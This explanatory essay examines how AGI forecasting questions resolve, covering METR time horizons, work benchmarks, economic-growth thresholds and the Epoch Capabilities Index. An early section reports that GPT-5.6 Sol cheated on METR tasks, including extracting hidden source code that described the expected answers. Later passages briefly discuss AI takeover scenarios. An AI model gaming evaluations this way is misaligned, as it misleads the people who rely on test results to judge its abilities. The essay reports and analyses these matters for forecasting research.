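A model's 50% horizon can fall when the model improves. Leading models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon. METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if it had made no mistakes on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. The original result would therefore meet a 10-hour threshold for the 50% horizon, but the recalculated one would not, even though it assumes better performance.

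OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to evaluate. METR (2026) tested the model that June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends greatly on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Over 10 hours? | Over 20 or 40 hours? |
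|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | No |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given | Yes | Yes |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend in a question about ability, since a model that looks up the answer hasn't done the task. Counting it as failure can understate what the model could have done honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative.

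This suite has few long tasks, and none takes more than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the 20- and 40-hour options are both above that limit. The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be the ones METR has overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

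METR published a new version of the chart in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents results that include much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage. But the market's rules refer to METR's page without naming a version of the task suite. If a model is above 40 hours on one version and below it on the other, the creator will have to use his judgement.

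A better question would specify the version, count cheating as failure and state whether corrections apply. It could also require the lower end of METR's 95% interval to exceed the threshold. Under that rule, Sol's strictest result wouldn't pass even a 10-hour threshold, because its interval starts at 5 hours. The drawback is that the question would resolve later, since a shortage of long tasks can keep the lower end below the threshold even when the model is good enough.

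### Results on paid and realistic work

Other researchers take their tasks from real jobs. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The AI gets a request, often with reference files, and produces something like a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Professionals from the same occupation compare its work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 that December.

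A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, with very different results. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. On average, a project took the freelancer about 29 hours and was worth about $630. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

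GPT-5 matched or beat the experts in about 39% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the gap comes from differences between the tasks. A GDPval task comes with instructions and materials and ends with a document. A freelance project may need several kinds of file that have to fit together, and one broken animation or missing drawing can make a client reject the whole project. If a project has 20 parts and an AI gets each part right 95% of the time, it gets them all right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Design and video projects also require the AI to see what it has made, which many written tasks don't.

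Those results are more than a year old. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released a harder test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes it as covering 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and software engineering. The Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) that agents get up to eight hours per task and work in realistic settings. In finance, they have to find what they need among thousands of files. Tamindir also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Carbon scored above zero in finance.

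The low scores are partly due to safety filters. According to SemiAnalysis, the filters lowered the scores of both Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra ranks first when the three fields where they intervened are excluded. When a filter blocks a biology task, the failure reflects the company's policy, so it would be a false negative for a question about general intelligence. An employer who needs the work done, however, may not care about the reason.

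GDPval's choice of fields follows the structure of the economy, but Kan and colleagues call it a mistake to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where advanced AI is most valuable, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. That makes sense for tracking the progress of the best models, but it is an odd basis for an AGI question, because a system could do well in all 11 fields and still be very bad at processing insurance claims.

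Astra's scores depend heavily on the test. The first row comes from Tamindir, and the others come from *Code, bureautique, recherche*, a September comparison by the French business site Journal du Net.

| Test | Type of work | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPx | Long tasks in 11 specialised fields | 9.6% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work on a computer | 59.3% |
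| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 73.5% |

All four are presented as tests of work, but a 50% threshold would be met on two and missed on the other two. The ranking of models also varies, with Opus 5.5 beating Astra by eight points on OSWorld 2.0 and trailing it slightly on AutomationBench. A question writer's choice of test therefore has a large effect on when the question resolves, and the headline "AI can do most remote work" is too vague to show readers which test was chosen.

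### Whether software can stand for everything else

METR measures time horizons on tasks that suit AI unusually well. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and developers can train models heavily on work that a computer can check. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or outside contractor with little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score. For these reasons, METR rejects the idea that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could do every job.

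METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields and also found rapid growth, but at very different levels. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual computer work. The OSWorld scores suggest that models have since become much better at operating computers, so the old ratio is not a reliable guide to 2026 models. Still, the gap shows that models can meet a threshold on software tasks years before they meet the same threshold elsewhere.

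A task's length isn't always a good guide to how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether a model could do it.

The November update to METR's chart included tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's staff scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but the models kept improving exponentially on some of the tasks with checkable answers.

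Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap is widening. He writes that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Data from real use are better evidence about real work, but the companies chose which figures to collect and publish, and Naam had little from Anthropic to compare them with. METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than most work, so his criticism does not contradict METR's own claims.

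Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure it with simulated vending-machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These experiments resemble messy work more closely than a coding test does, but they are small and hard to repeat, so they make poor resolution criteria.

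### Automating AI research instead

One response is that forecasts should focus on when AI could take over the work of improving AI, rather than on generality. An AI that could do this work might quickly learn to do everything else, so it would hardly matter when it learned to handle insurance claims. On this view, the emphasis on software in METR's tasks is a strength, because AI companies write software.

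The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, uses a milestone of this kind called the *automated coder*, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. It needn't be able to choose research directions or do any other job. The group uses METR's horizons to estimate when such an AI will arrive. A commenter on Manifold's 2026 market noticed that the group's December 2025 update seemed to rely on the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one. That change would make sense, because an automated coder has to work without human coders to catch its mistakes.

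How much an automated coder would speed up research depends on how much of the research is coding. Suppose coding takes 60% of a project's time and AI reduces that to zero. The other 40% remains, so the project goes 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as fast. Any further gain has to come from choosing better experiments, running them faster or interpreting them better. METR's finding that models were bad at designing evaluations is discouraging, because designing evaluations is part of AI research.

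METR now tries to measure the effect on research more directly. In September, METR (2026) set out to assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR ran five tasks over 10 business days, including a contest to train a small language model under a tight budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. A later METR study, much of it redacted, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports. A forecasting question based on such estimates would be closer to what worries people about AI research, but outsiders would struggle to check the answer because the evidence is inside the company.

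The argument for watching AI research is strong if the aim is to anticipate rapid change, but it doesn't make the automated coder a criterion for AGI. A system could replace every programmer at OpenAI and still be unable to run a call centre, so treating it as AGI would be a false positive. If the feedback loop turned out to be weak, the system could remain that limited for years.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra made a similar case for choosing a milestone to fit its purpose, and she chose a much harder one. She studies whether AI could take over the world, and she asks when there will be a "completely self-sufficient AI population". If every human suddenly died, these AIs could keep the power on, repair their machines, make new chips and go on copying themselves indefinitely. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects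 people who say AGI has already arrived to find that forecast crazy, and she sees exposing this disagreement as a merit of the milestone.

The self-sufficiency criterion would produce almost no false positives, because the AIs would have to run mines, factories and power stations as well as do research. For the same reason, if robots lagged behind, AIs would meet it long after a purely intellectual AGI existed. The criterion also depends on people having handed over the machinery, which Cotra accepts because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as soon as they can. It is harder to tell whether the criterion has been met. She foresees a period when AI does most of the work, a few people still help occasionally, and nobody is sure whether the system could manage without them. Nobody would want to test this by removing those people.

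## Criteria based on economic change

Some question writers ask about the size of the economy instead of testing the AI, because statistics offices publish figures on economic output independently of any debate about AGI. They assume that sufficiently powerful AI would change the size of the economy beyond anything in the historical record.

### Defining AI by its effects

The idea comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which in 2016 was preparing to make risks from advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term *transformative AI* for a future system that "precipitates" a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a later note, Open Philanthropy stressed that it meant a much larger change than what people usually call a "fourth industrial revolution".

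*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that older terms such as "human-level AI" and AGI imply that the systems to worry about are human-like or general. Karnofsky's term, "transformative AI", doesn't imply either. It would include a collection of narrow programs that remade the economy, but not a highly capable general system that changed little. Forecasters can use it without defining intelligence or choosing a test for it. However, transformative AI is a different target from AGI, so a question about it is informative about AGI only if generality and economic upheaval arrive at around the same time.

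It is also hard to say what counts as comparable to the industrial revolution. By rough estimates, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, partly thanks to computers, so someone could argue that ordinary software already qualifies. The word "precipitates" is ambiguous too. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* describes a scenario in which AI from 2025 would take ten years to transform the world, while AI from 2026 would take only one. The 2026 system brings about the transition, but the 2025 system could have done so as well, and the definition doesn't settle whether the 2025 system was transformative.

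In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra replaced the historical comparison with a growth rate. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. It now grows by 2% or 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would mean 20% to 30%. At 20%, the world economy doubles in less than four years. Cotra's definition assumes that people use the AI everywhere it would be profitable, so it describes the growth AI could cause. Forecasting questions depend on actual growth, which may reach that rate much later or not at all.

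### Why anyone expects 30% growth

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered whether economic growth above 30% a year is credible. He argues that for most of history growth sped up because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop. Since 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI can do people's work, extra output can pay for more AI workers, and the loop starts again. Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

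Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how cheap the AI workers would have to be. Even in a simple model with no technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7),

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that people save and invest. From hardware prices and a guess at how much computation a brain performs, they put c at about $15,000. The economy would then need to save about 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

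The model also shows how a generally intelligent system could miss the threshold. In the model, growth is proportional to s × c^(−0.7), so doubling the cost of an AI worker reduces growth from 30% to about 18%. If each AI worker also needed a $100,000 industrial robot, growth would be about 7%. Robot prices might fall quickly, but until they did, growth would be far below 30% even if AI could do every job.

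### The rules of the main questions

Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* opened on 30 August 2020, long before AI systems neared the site's first AGI criteria. Like Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, it compares output with the highest level in any earlier year. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that no year before 2043 will pass the same threshold, and Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* put his chances at 84% in December 2024.

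The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a lower threshold. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute, forecasters estimated the chance that world output in some year before 2100 would be more than 15% above the highest output of any previous full year. The institute's follow-up survey used this criterion to define transformative AI.

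In August 2026, a group that included the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll agreed on a bet about US economic growth. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000 that growth would be fast, so it breaks even on average if the chance of fast growth is 20%.

| Question | Measure | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
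| Metaculus, output | World real GDP in a year | 130% | Highest earlier year |
| Metaculus, energy | World energy consumption in a year | 130% | Every earlier year |
| Persuasion tournament | World real GDP in a year | 115% | Highest full earlier year |
| US growth bet | US real GDP per person in a quarter, by end of 2033 | 115% | Highest quarter at least a year earlier |

Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* is designed for a future in which AI overpowers people. The human economy might then collapse while the AI builds power stations and factories for its own purposes. Measured output would fall, but energy use would soar. Energy is also measured in physical units, so it needs no correction for inflation. However, an efficient AI economy might produce much more without using much more energy. Nineteen people answered Metaculus'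 *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024), and the upper quartile of their combined forecast was seven times the lower one.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with a criterion that was met if world energy use either doubled or halved within one year. Including a halving would cover a collapse in which the AI builds nothing. The question assumed that AI progress had already accelerated dramatically. Without that condition, a nuclear war that halved energy use could resolve the question as Yes.

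Barnett and the user will_aldred opened Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* on 8 November 2023. It concerns the broader concept, which Longterm Wiki paraphrases as AI that can compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years. That paraphrase would be a poor resolution rule, because people would disagree about how much progress a normal decade contains. In February 2026, the question's median was 19 years earlier than that of the output-threshold question, so forecasters evidently don't treat the two as versions of the same question.

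The choice of data source can affect how such questions resolve. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* accepts inflation-adjusted figures from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another credible institution. If one institution reports 131% and the others 128%, the market resolves Yes unless its creator rejects the higher figure. The US bet relies on a single official series. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the statistics agency's third estimate, and later revisions do not reopen the bet.

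The bet's terms also count only humans as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. However, output per person can still rise because there are fewer people. If a catastrophe killed one person in seven while machines kept output constant, output per person would rise by 17%, and MacAskill's side would win.

### Comparing with the highest earlier year

Under a rule based on ordinary annual growth, a question could resolve Yes after a disaster. Suppose output falls from 100 to 80 in a war or pandemic and recovers to 104 the next year. Annual growth is 104/80 − 1, or 30%. If the rule instead compares output with its highest earlier level, output is at only 104%, far short of 130%, and the question doesn't resolve. The COVID-19 pandemic had a mild version of this effect. After one trader on the Manifold market cited a figure of 9% for world growth in 2021, another believed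 it was only 2.6% by the second measure.

The same rule can delay a Yes when AI drives the recovery. If a war cuts output from 100 to 60 and AI then raises it by 45% a year, output reaches 87, 126 and 183 over the next three years. It is below the old peak in the first year and only 26% above it in the second, so it first meets the 130% threshold in the third. This delay seems acceptable because crashes and recoveries are far more common than explosive economic growth.

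Measuring growth by calendar year causes another delay. Suppose output is flat until 1 July 2030 and then grows at a steady 32% a year. Average output is 3.6% higher in 2030 than in 2029, and 28% higher in 2031 than in 2030. The first year to pass a 30% threshold is 2032, and the figures for that year come out in 2033. With quarterly data and the US bet's method of comparison, the same growth would pass the threshold in the third quarter of 2031.

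### Transformation without fast growth, and the reverse

A growth threshold measures the speed of a change rather than its size. Suppose automation eventually triples output. If this takes four years, growth averages 32% a year, so it must exceed 30% in at least one year. If it takes five, growth averages 25% and the question may never resolve. If it takes twenty, growth averages under 6%. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* says such AI would affect human well-being, state power and international security as well as the global economy. AI could permanently change who governs a country without making its economy grow faster.

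Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could also prevent the growth. They think this would usually require lasting global coordination, while the rewards for not cooperating are large and the cost of training AI keeps falling. Their argument suggests that a permanent block is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a ten-year delay, which would be enough to make a forecast date misleading. A war could also cause such a delay by destroying chip factories or power stations.

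Official statistics also leave out some of the value AI creates. If someone stops paying a translator $500 a year and uses a free AI system instead, measured output includes whatever that person buys with the savings but not the value of the free translations. New products are also hard to count. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore require figures from agencies that measure new products and prices at least as well as American and British agencies do today. This guards against statistics getting worse but doesn't fix their existing gaps. Missing a few percentage points of growth would rarely matter if the true figure were 50%, but it could easily decide the outcome if the figure were near 15%.

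None of the output and energy thresholds in the table requires AI to be the cause. Metaculus' *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2022 essay, suggests fusion power, nanotechnology and automation by weak AI, such as driverless cars, as other possible sources of very fast growth. But it also reports that annual world growth peaked at only 6.6% in the previous sixty years, so a jump to 30% from fusion alone would be astonishing. A more plausible false positive is a large set of specialised AI systems, none of them general, that together do most of the economy's work. Requiring proof that one general system caused the growth would exclude this case, but nobody would know how to attribute the growth.

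For people worried about catastrophe, the most important objection to economic criteria is that danger may come before growth. A commenter on the forecasting group Samotsvety's AGI timelines, who also criticised adversarial Turing tests, wrote that economic growth is easy to verify and changes continuously, so people can check their forecasts every year. But growth probably lags behind the most advanced AI, which might pose the greatest risk. The commenter suggested forecasting both output and energy use, because the difference might show how likely a person thinks an AI takeover is. That works only if the AI would need a large industrial base to take over.

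Checking growth each year is less helpful if growth jumps suddenly. According to the 2022 essay, Metaculus forecasters in February 2022 expected ten-year average growth to reach 10% at about the same time as growth in a single year reached 30%. This would make sense if they expected a sudden boom, since four years of 30% growth after six years of no growth would raise the ten-year average above 10%. In that case, growth might look normal until shortly before the question resolved.

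### The lag between ability and use

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He calls the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

Alexander starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of computer companies at the same stage. Advanced AI could also do much of the work needed to adopt it. A company that adopts computers needs technicians, security experts and specialist software, whereas an AI system could provide all of these and train the staff. Regulation is his main reason to expect a longer gap, though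 he notes that it has delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

His median estimate is that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive within four years of AGI. So in most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI exists before ordinary businesses have finished adopting human-level AI. His median for when people could no longer stop a hostile AI is ten years after AGI, the same as his median for diffusion. These numbers are one writer's guesses, and he calls the last "hand-wavey". If they are about right, a criterion based on widespread use would be a poor warning.

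Economists expect much less growth than the thresholds require, even from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. Economists forecast growth of only 3.5% in a "rapid" scenario where, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability.

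Many people would call the AI in that scenario AGI. If the economists are right, growth would still fall far short of 15%, so both the 15% and 30% thresholds would give false negatives. The economists may be wrong, since no economy has ever had such workers and their forecasts rely on historical growth rates. They also cite slow adoption, ageing populations, policy responses and infrastructure shortages. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI will improve. A forecast of 30% growth therefore depends largely on economic assumptions.

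The tournament's follow-up survey, which the institute ran from November 2022 to February 2023, supports the same conclusion. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070 and 15% growth a 3.8% chance of occurring by then. If such growth can't happen without AGI, superforecasters thought that AGI, if it arrived by 2070, had roughly a 29% chance (3.8/13) of producing it by that date. The experts' medians were 25% and 16%, which implies 64%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the two groups clearly disagreed about the consequences of AGI as well as its timing.

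Metaculus forecasters also disagree on the link between human-level AI and economic growth. In October 2025, forecasters on *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance of a year with at least 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. In August 2026, forecasters on *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* gave less than a 25% chance of any such year this century. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless the second group doubts that human-level AI will arrive in time. Only 52 people contributed to the second forecast, so a few sceptical economists could account for the difference.

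Data on AI's actual economic effects are still mixed. Karger and colleagues review estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth, which range from about 0.07 percentage points, from Daron Acemoglu, to as much as 1.3 points, from an OECD study. Research on individual firms finds that AI raises productivity, but its effect on whole economies depends heavily on how fast firms adopt it. As of March 2026, economists couldn't clearly separate AI's effect on the economy from normal fluctuations, so forecasters can't yet use a growth criterion to distinguish today's systems from much weaker ones.

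### Employment, revenue and automated tasks

A question with a milder threshold would resolve sooner. The simplest change is to lower the required growth rate, but inflation can then help meet the threshold if growth is measured in nominal terms. Manifold's *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double* allows ten years for US output to double without adjusting for inflation, which requires growth of 7.2% a year. If prices rise by 5% a year, real growth of 2.1% is enough, and the US economy has already grown that fast without AGI.

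Employment is closer to what most people fear from AI, but it also falls for many other reasons. In the survey's rapid scenario, the share of American adults who work or look for work falls from 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI accounts for only about half of the drop. Ageing and other trends alone would reduce the share to about 58.5%, so a criterion of "below 59%" would be met even if AI had no effect. Recessions and generous pensions could also cause a false positive.

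Narrowing the measure to workers exposed to AI doesn't fully solve this. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Karger and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but that these weren't strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI. Some of the apparent replacement by AI may instead be due to weak demand or changes in how companies organise work.

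An employment criterion can also remain unmet after AGI exists. In February 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus was that US labour force participation would fall below 10% in 2224, long after the forecast date for AGI. The 2022 essay explains why people might keep working alongside superior machines. If an AI worker produces far more value in mining than in entertainment, its owner may use it for mining and leave entertainment to people, even though the AI would be better at both. This could keep people employed, but not necessarily at decent wages.

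AI revenue is easy to count because companies report it, but it measures sales rather than capability. If early revenue is concentrated in a few fields, as SemiAnalysis expects, systems excellent at programming and finance but poor at most other work could meet a high threshold. Adding up companies' revenue would also count some money twice, because one AI company often pays another for its models. Revenue can also fall as AI improves. For example, if competition cuts prices by 90% and customers use five times as much, revenue halves.

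The share of tasks that AI has automated comes closest to measuring general ability, provided that the list of tasks is broad. The result depends on how the question weights the tasks. If AI takes over nine of a job's ten tasks, but those nine fill only 20% of the working day, the job is 90% automated by number of tasks and 20% automated by hours. Companies also reorganise jobs around what machines do well, and the list goes out of date as people take on new tasks. If the list is fixed, an economy can automate nearly everything on it and still employ people at work that nobody had listed. Tractors and combine harvesters similarly took over most of the farm work of 1800 without being intelligent.

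## Questions settled by a capability index

A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, so no single exam or video game decides the result. Because it measures AI directly, it can rise long before the economy changes. Traders on Manifold already bet on one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched in 2025. The ECI draws on 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

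### How the index compares models that took different tests

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C. Each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each test also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and the first ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model's capability must rise by about 35 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and by only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

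Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one has a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 140 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 160 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 170 | 99% | 73% |

In practice only the test scores are known, and the statistical model infers the systems' abilities and the tests' difficulties from them. B scored 88% on the easy test, which puts it 20 points above that test, and 12% on the hard test, which puts it 20 points below that one, so the tests must be 40 points apart. The model can then compare A with C even if A took only the easy test and C only the hard one.

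In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The current index jointly estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope, and gives each model a score with a 90% interval. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The example also shows why the scale can continue after a test saturates. The easy test separates C from D by about one percentage point, which chance variation could hide, but the hard test separates them by 23 points. The scale can keep growing as long as someone adds harder tests and some models get middling scores on both the old and new ones.

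Saturation could still leave a model without a score on the index, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls it "saturation-proof". Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. An AI that scored above 90% on all 41 tests would therefore get no score until harder tests were available, which would be a problem if that AI were the first AGI. The newest tests are also the hardest to place on the scale because few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these tests are.

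### The rules of the 2026 questions

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies a question from an annual forecasting survey by AI Digest. It resolves to the highest score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. Traders choose among ranges, most of them five points wide, and each range includes its lower limit but not its upper one. In spring 2026, when the leading score was about 159, traders expected a big rise.

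| Highest score in 2026 | Odds on 25 March | Odds in April |
|---|---|---|
| Below 160 | 6% | 4% |
| 160 to 165 | 11% | 6% |
| 165 to 170 | 21% | 18% |
| 170 to 175 | 29% | 28% |
| 175 to 180 | 19% | 26% |
| 180 or above | 14% | 19% |

The market has better rules on revisions than most questions about AI tests. If Epoch AI changes its method, rescales the scores or replaces some of the tests, the latest official scores count. But if the scores "change their meaning", the judge, the forecaster Eli Lifland, can adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. The rules include no criterion for telling a rescaling from a change of meaning. Lifland can also decide whether to count a model that came out in 2026 but wasn't evaluated by Epoch AI until the following January.

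Other parts of the rules don't fit the index. The AI must not cost more than paying people to do the same work equally well, and it must not have an unfair advantage over the humans in a "Human Performance section", but the market has no such section. This wording probably comes from a template for the survey's other questions. Taken literally, it would require Lifland to estimate human costs for dozens of tests and recalculate the index. He will more likely accept Epoch AI's number, but traders could use the wording to dispute it.

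Manifold's list of predictions for 2026, which has options on METR's time horizon, also has options on whether the ECI will reach particular thresholds. The rule for the ECI options is one line that links to the index and gives the leading score on 18 December 2025 as 154.

The two sets of rules could give different answers. Suppose the leading model scores 170.2 in November and a new estimate lowers its score to 169.6 in December. The year-end market would use 169.6, but the creator of the list might already have resolved "170 or above" as Yes in November.

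### Scores that change without a new model

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's score may shift slightly when new results arrive for other models, because the statistical model fits all the data together. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one Epoch AI table and 142.67 in a later one, a small change compared with o1's 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. GPT-5 nano's scores differed more, at 138.8 in one Epoch AI table and 141.1 in another, though the two tables may not treat the model's reasoning settings in the same way.

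A small change in the top score can change how a question resolves if the threshold is close. On 18 December 2025 the top model had 154 points, according to Manifold's list. In Epoch AI's later table, GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released a week before that date, has 155.07. Epoch AI may have evaluated it late or revised its score. A question on whether any model released in 2025 would reach 155 would have resolved Yes with the later data, but No at the end of the year if the top score was still 154.

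The way Epoch AI fixes the scale makes the frontier especially sensitive. If r is a model's raw score before scaling, its published score is

130 + 20 × (r − r of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (r of GPT-5 − r of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

If new data narrowed the gap between the raw scores of the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, by 5% and changed nothing else, a model at 167 would move to 130 + 37/0.95, or 168.9. o1 would move by only about 0.7 points. A leader at 169.5 would reach 170 if the gap shrank by 1.25%. Epoch AI has also said it may reconsider which models it uses to set the scale.

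Even without a revision, the ranges on Manifold are narrow compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Claude Fable 5, which led in June 2026 with 162.5, had a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is wider than one of Manifold's five-point ranges and equals more than five months of progress at the recent pace.

A question writer could reduce these problems by specifying an archived table on a fixed date or, as with time horizons, by requiring the lower end of the interval to pass the threshold. The second rule would have delayed a result like Fable 5's by almost three months. The writer could also define the threshold relative to familiar models. For example, forecasters could be asked when a model will be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above the original GPT-4, which in the later table means a score of 173.8. If Epoch AI rescaled the whole index, that score would change without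 affecting the answer. New estimates of the models' relative positions could still change the answer, but readers would know roughly how large an advance the question was about.

### What a threshold does and doesn't forecast

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and another of its estimates is about 15. The following dates assume growth from 167 at those rates.

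| Threshold | Points above 167 | Date at 14 to 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 3 | November 2026 |
| 180 | 13 | July or August 2027 |
| 200 | 33 | Between November 2028 and January 2029 |

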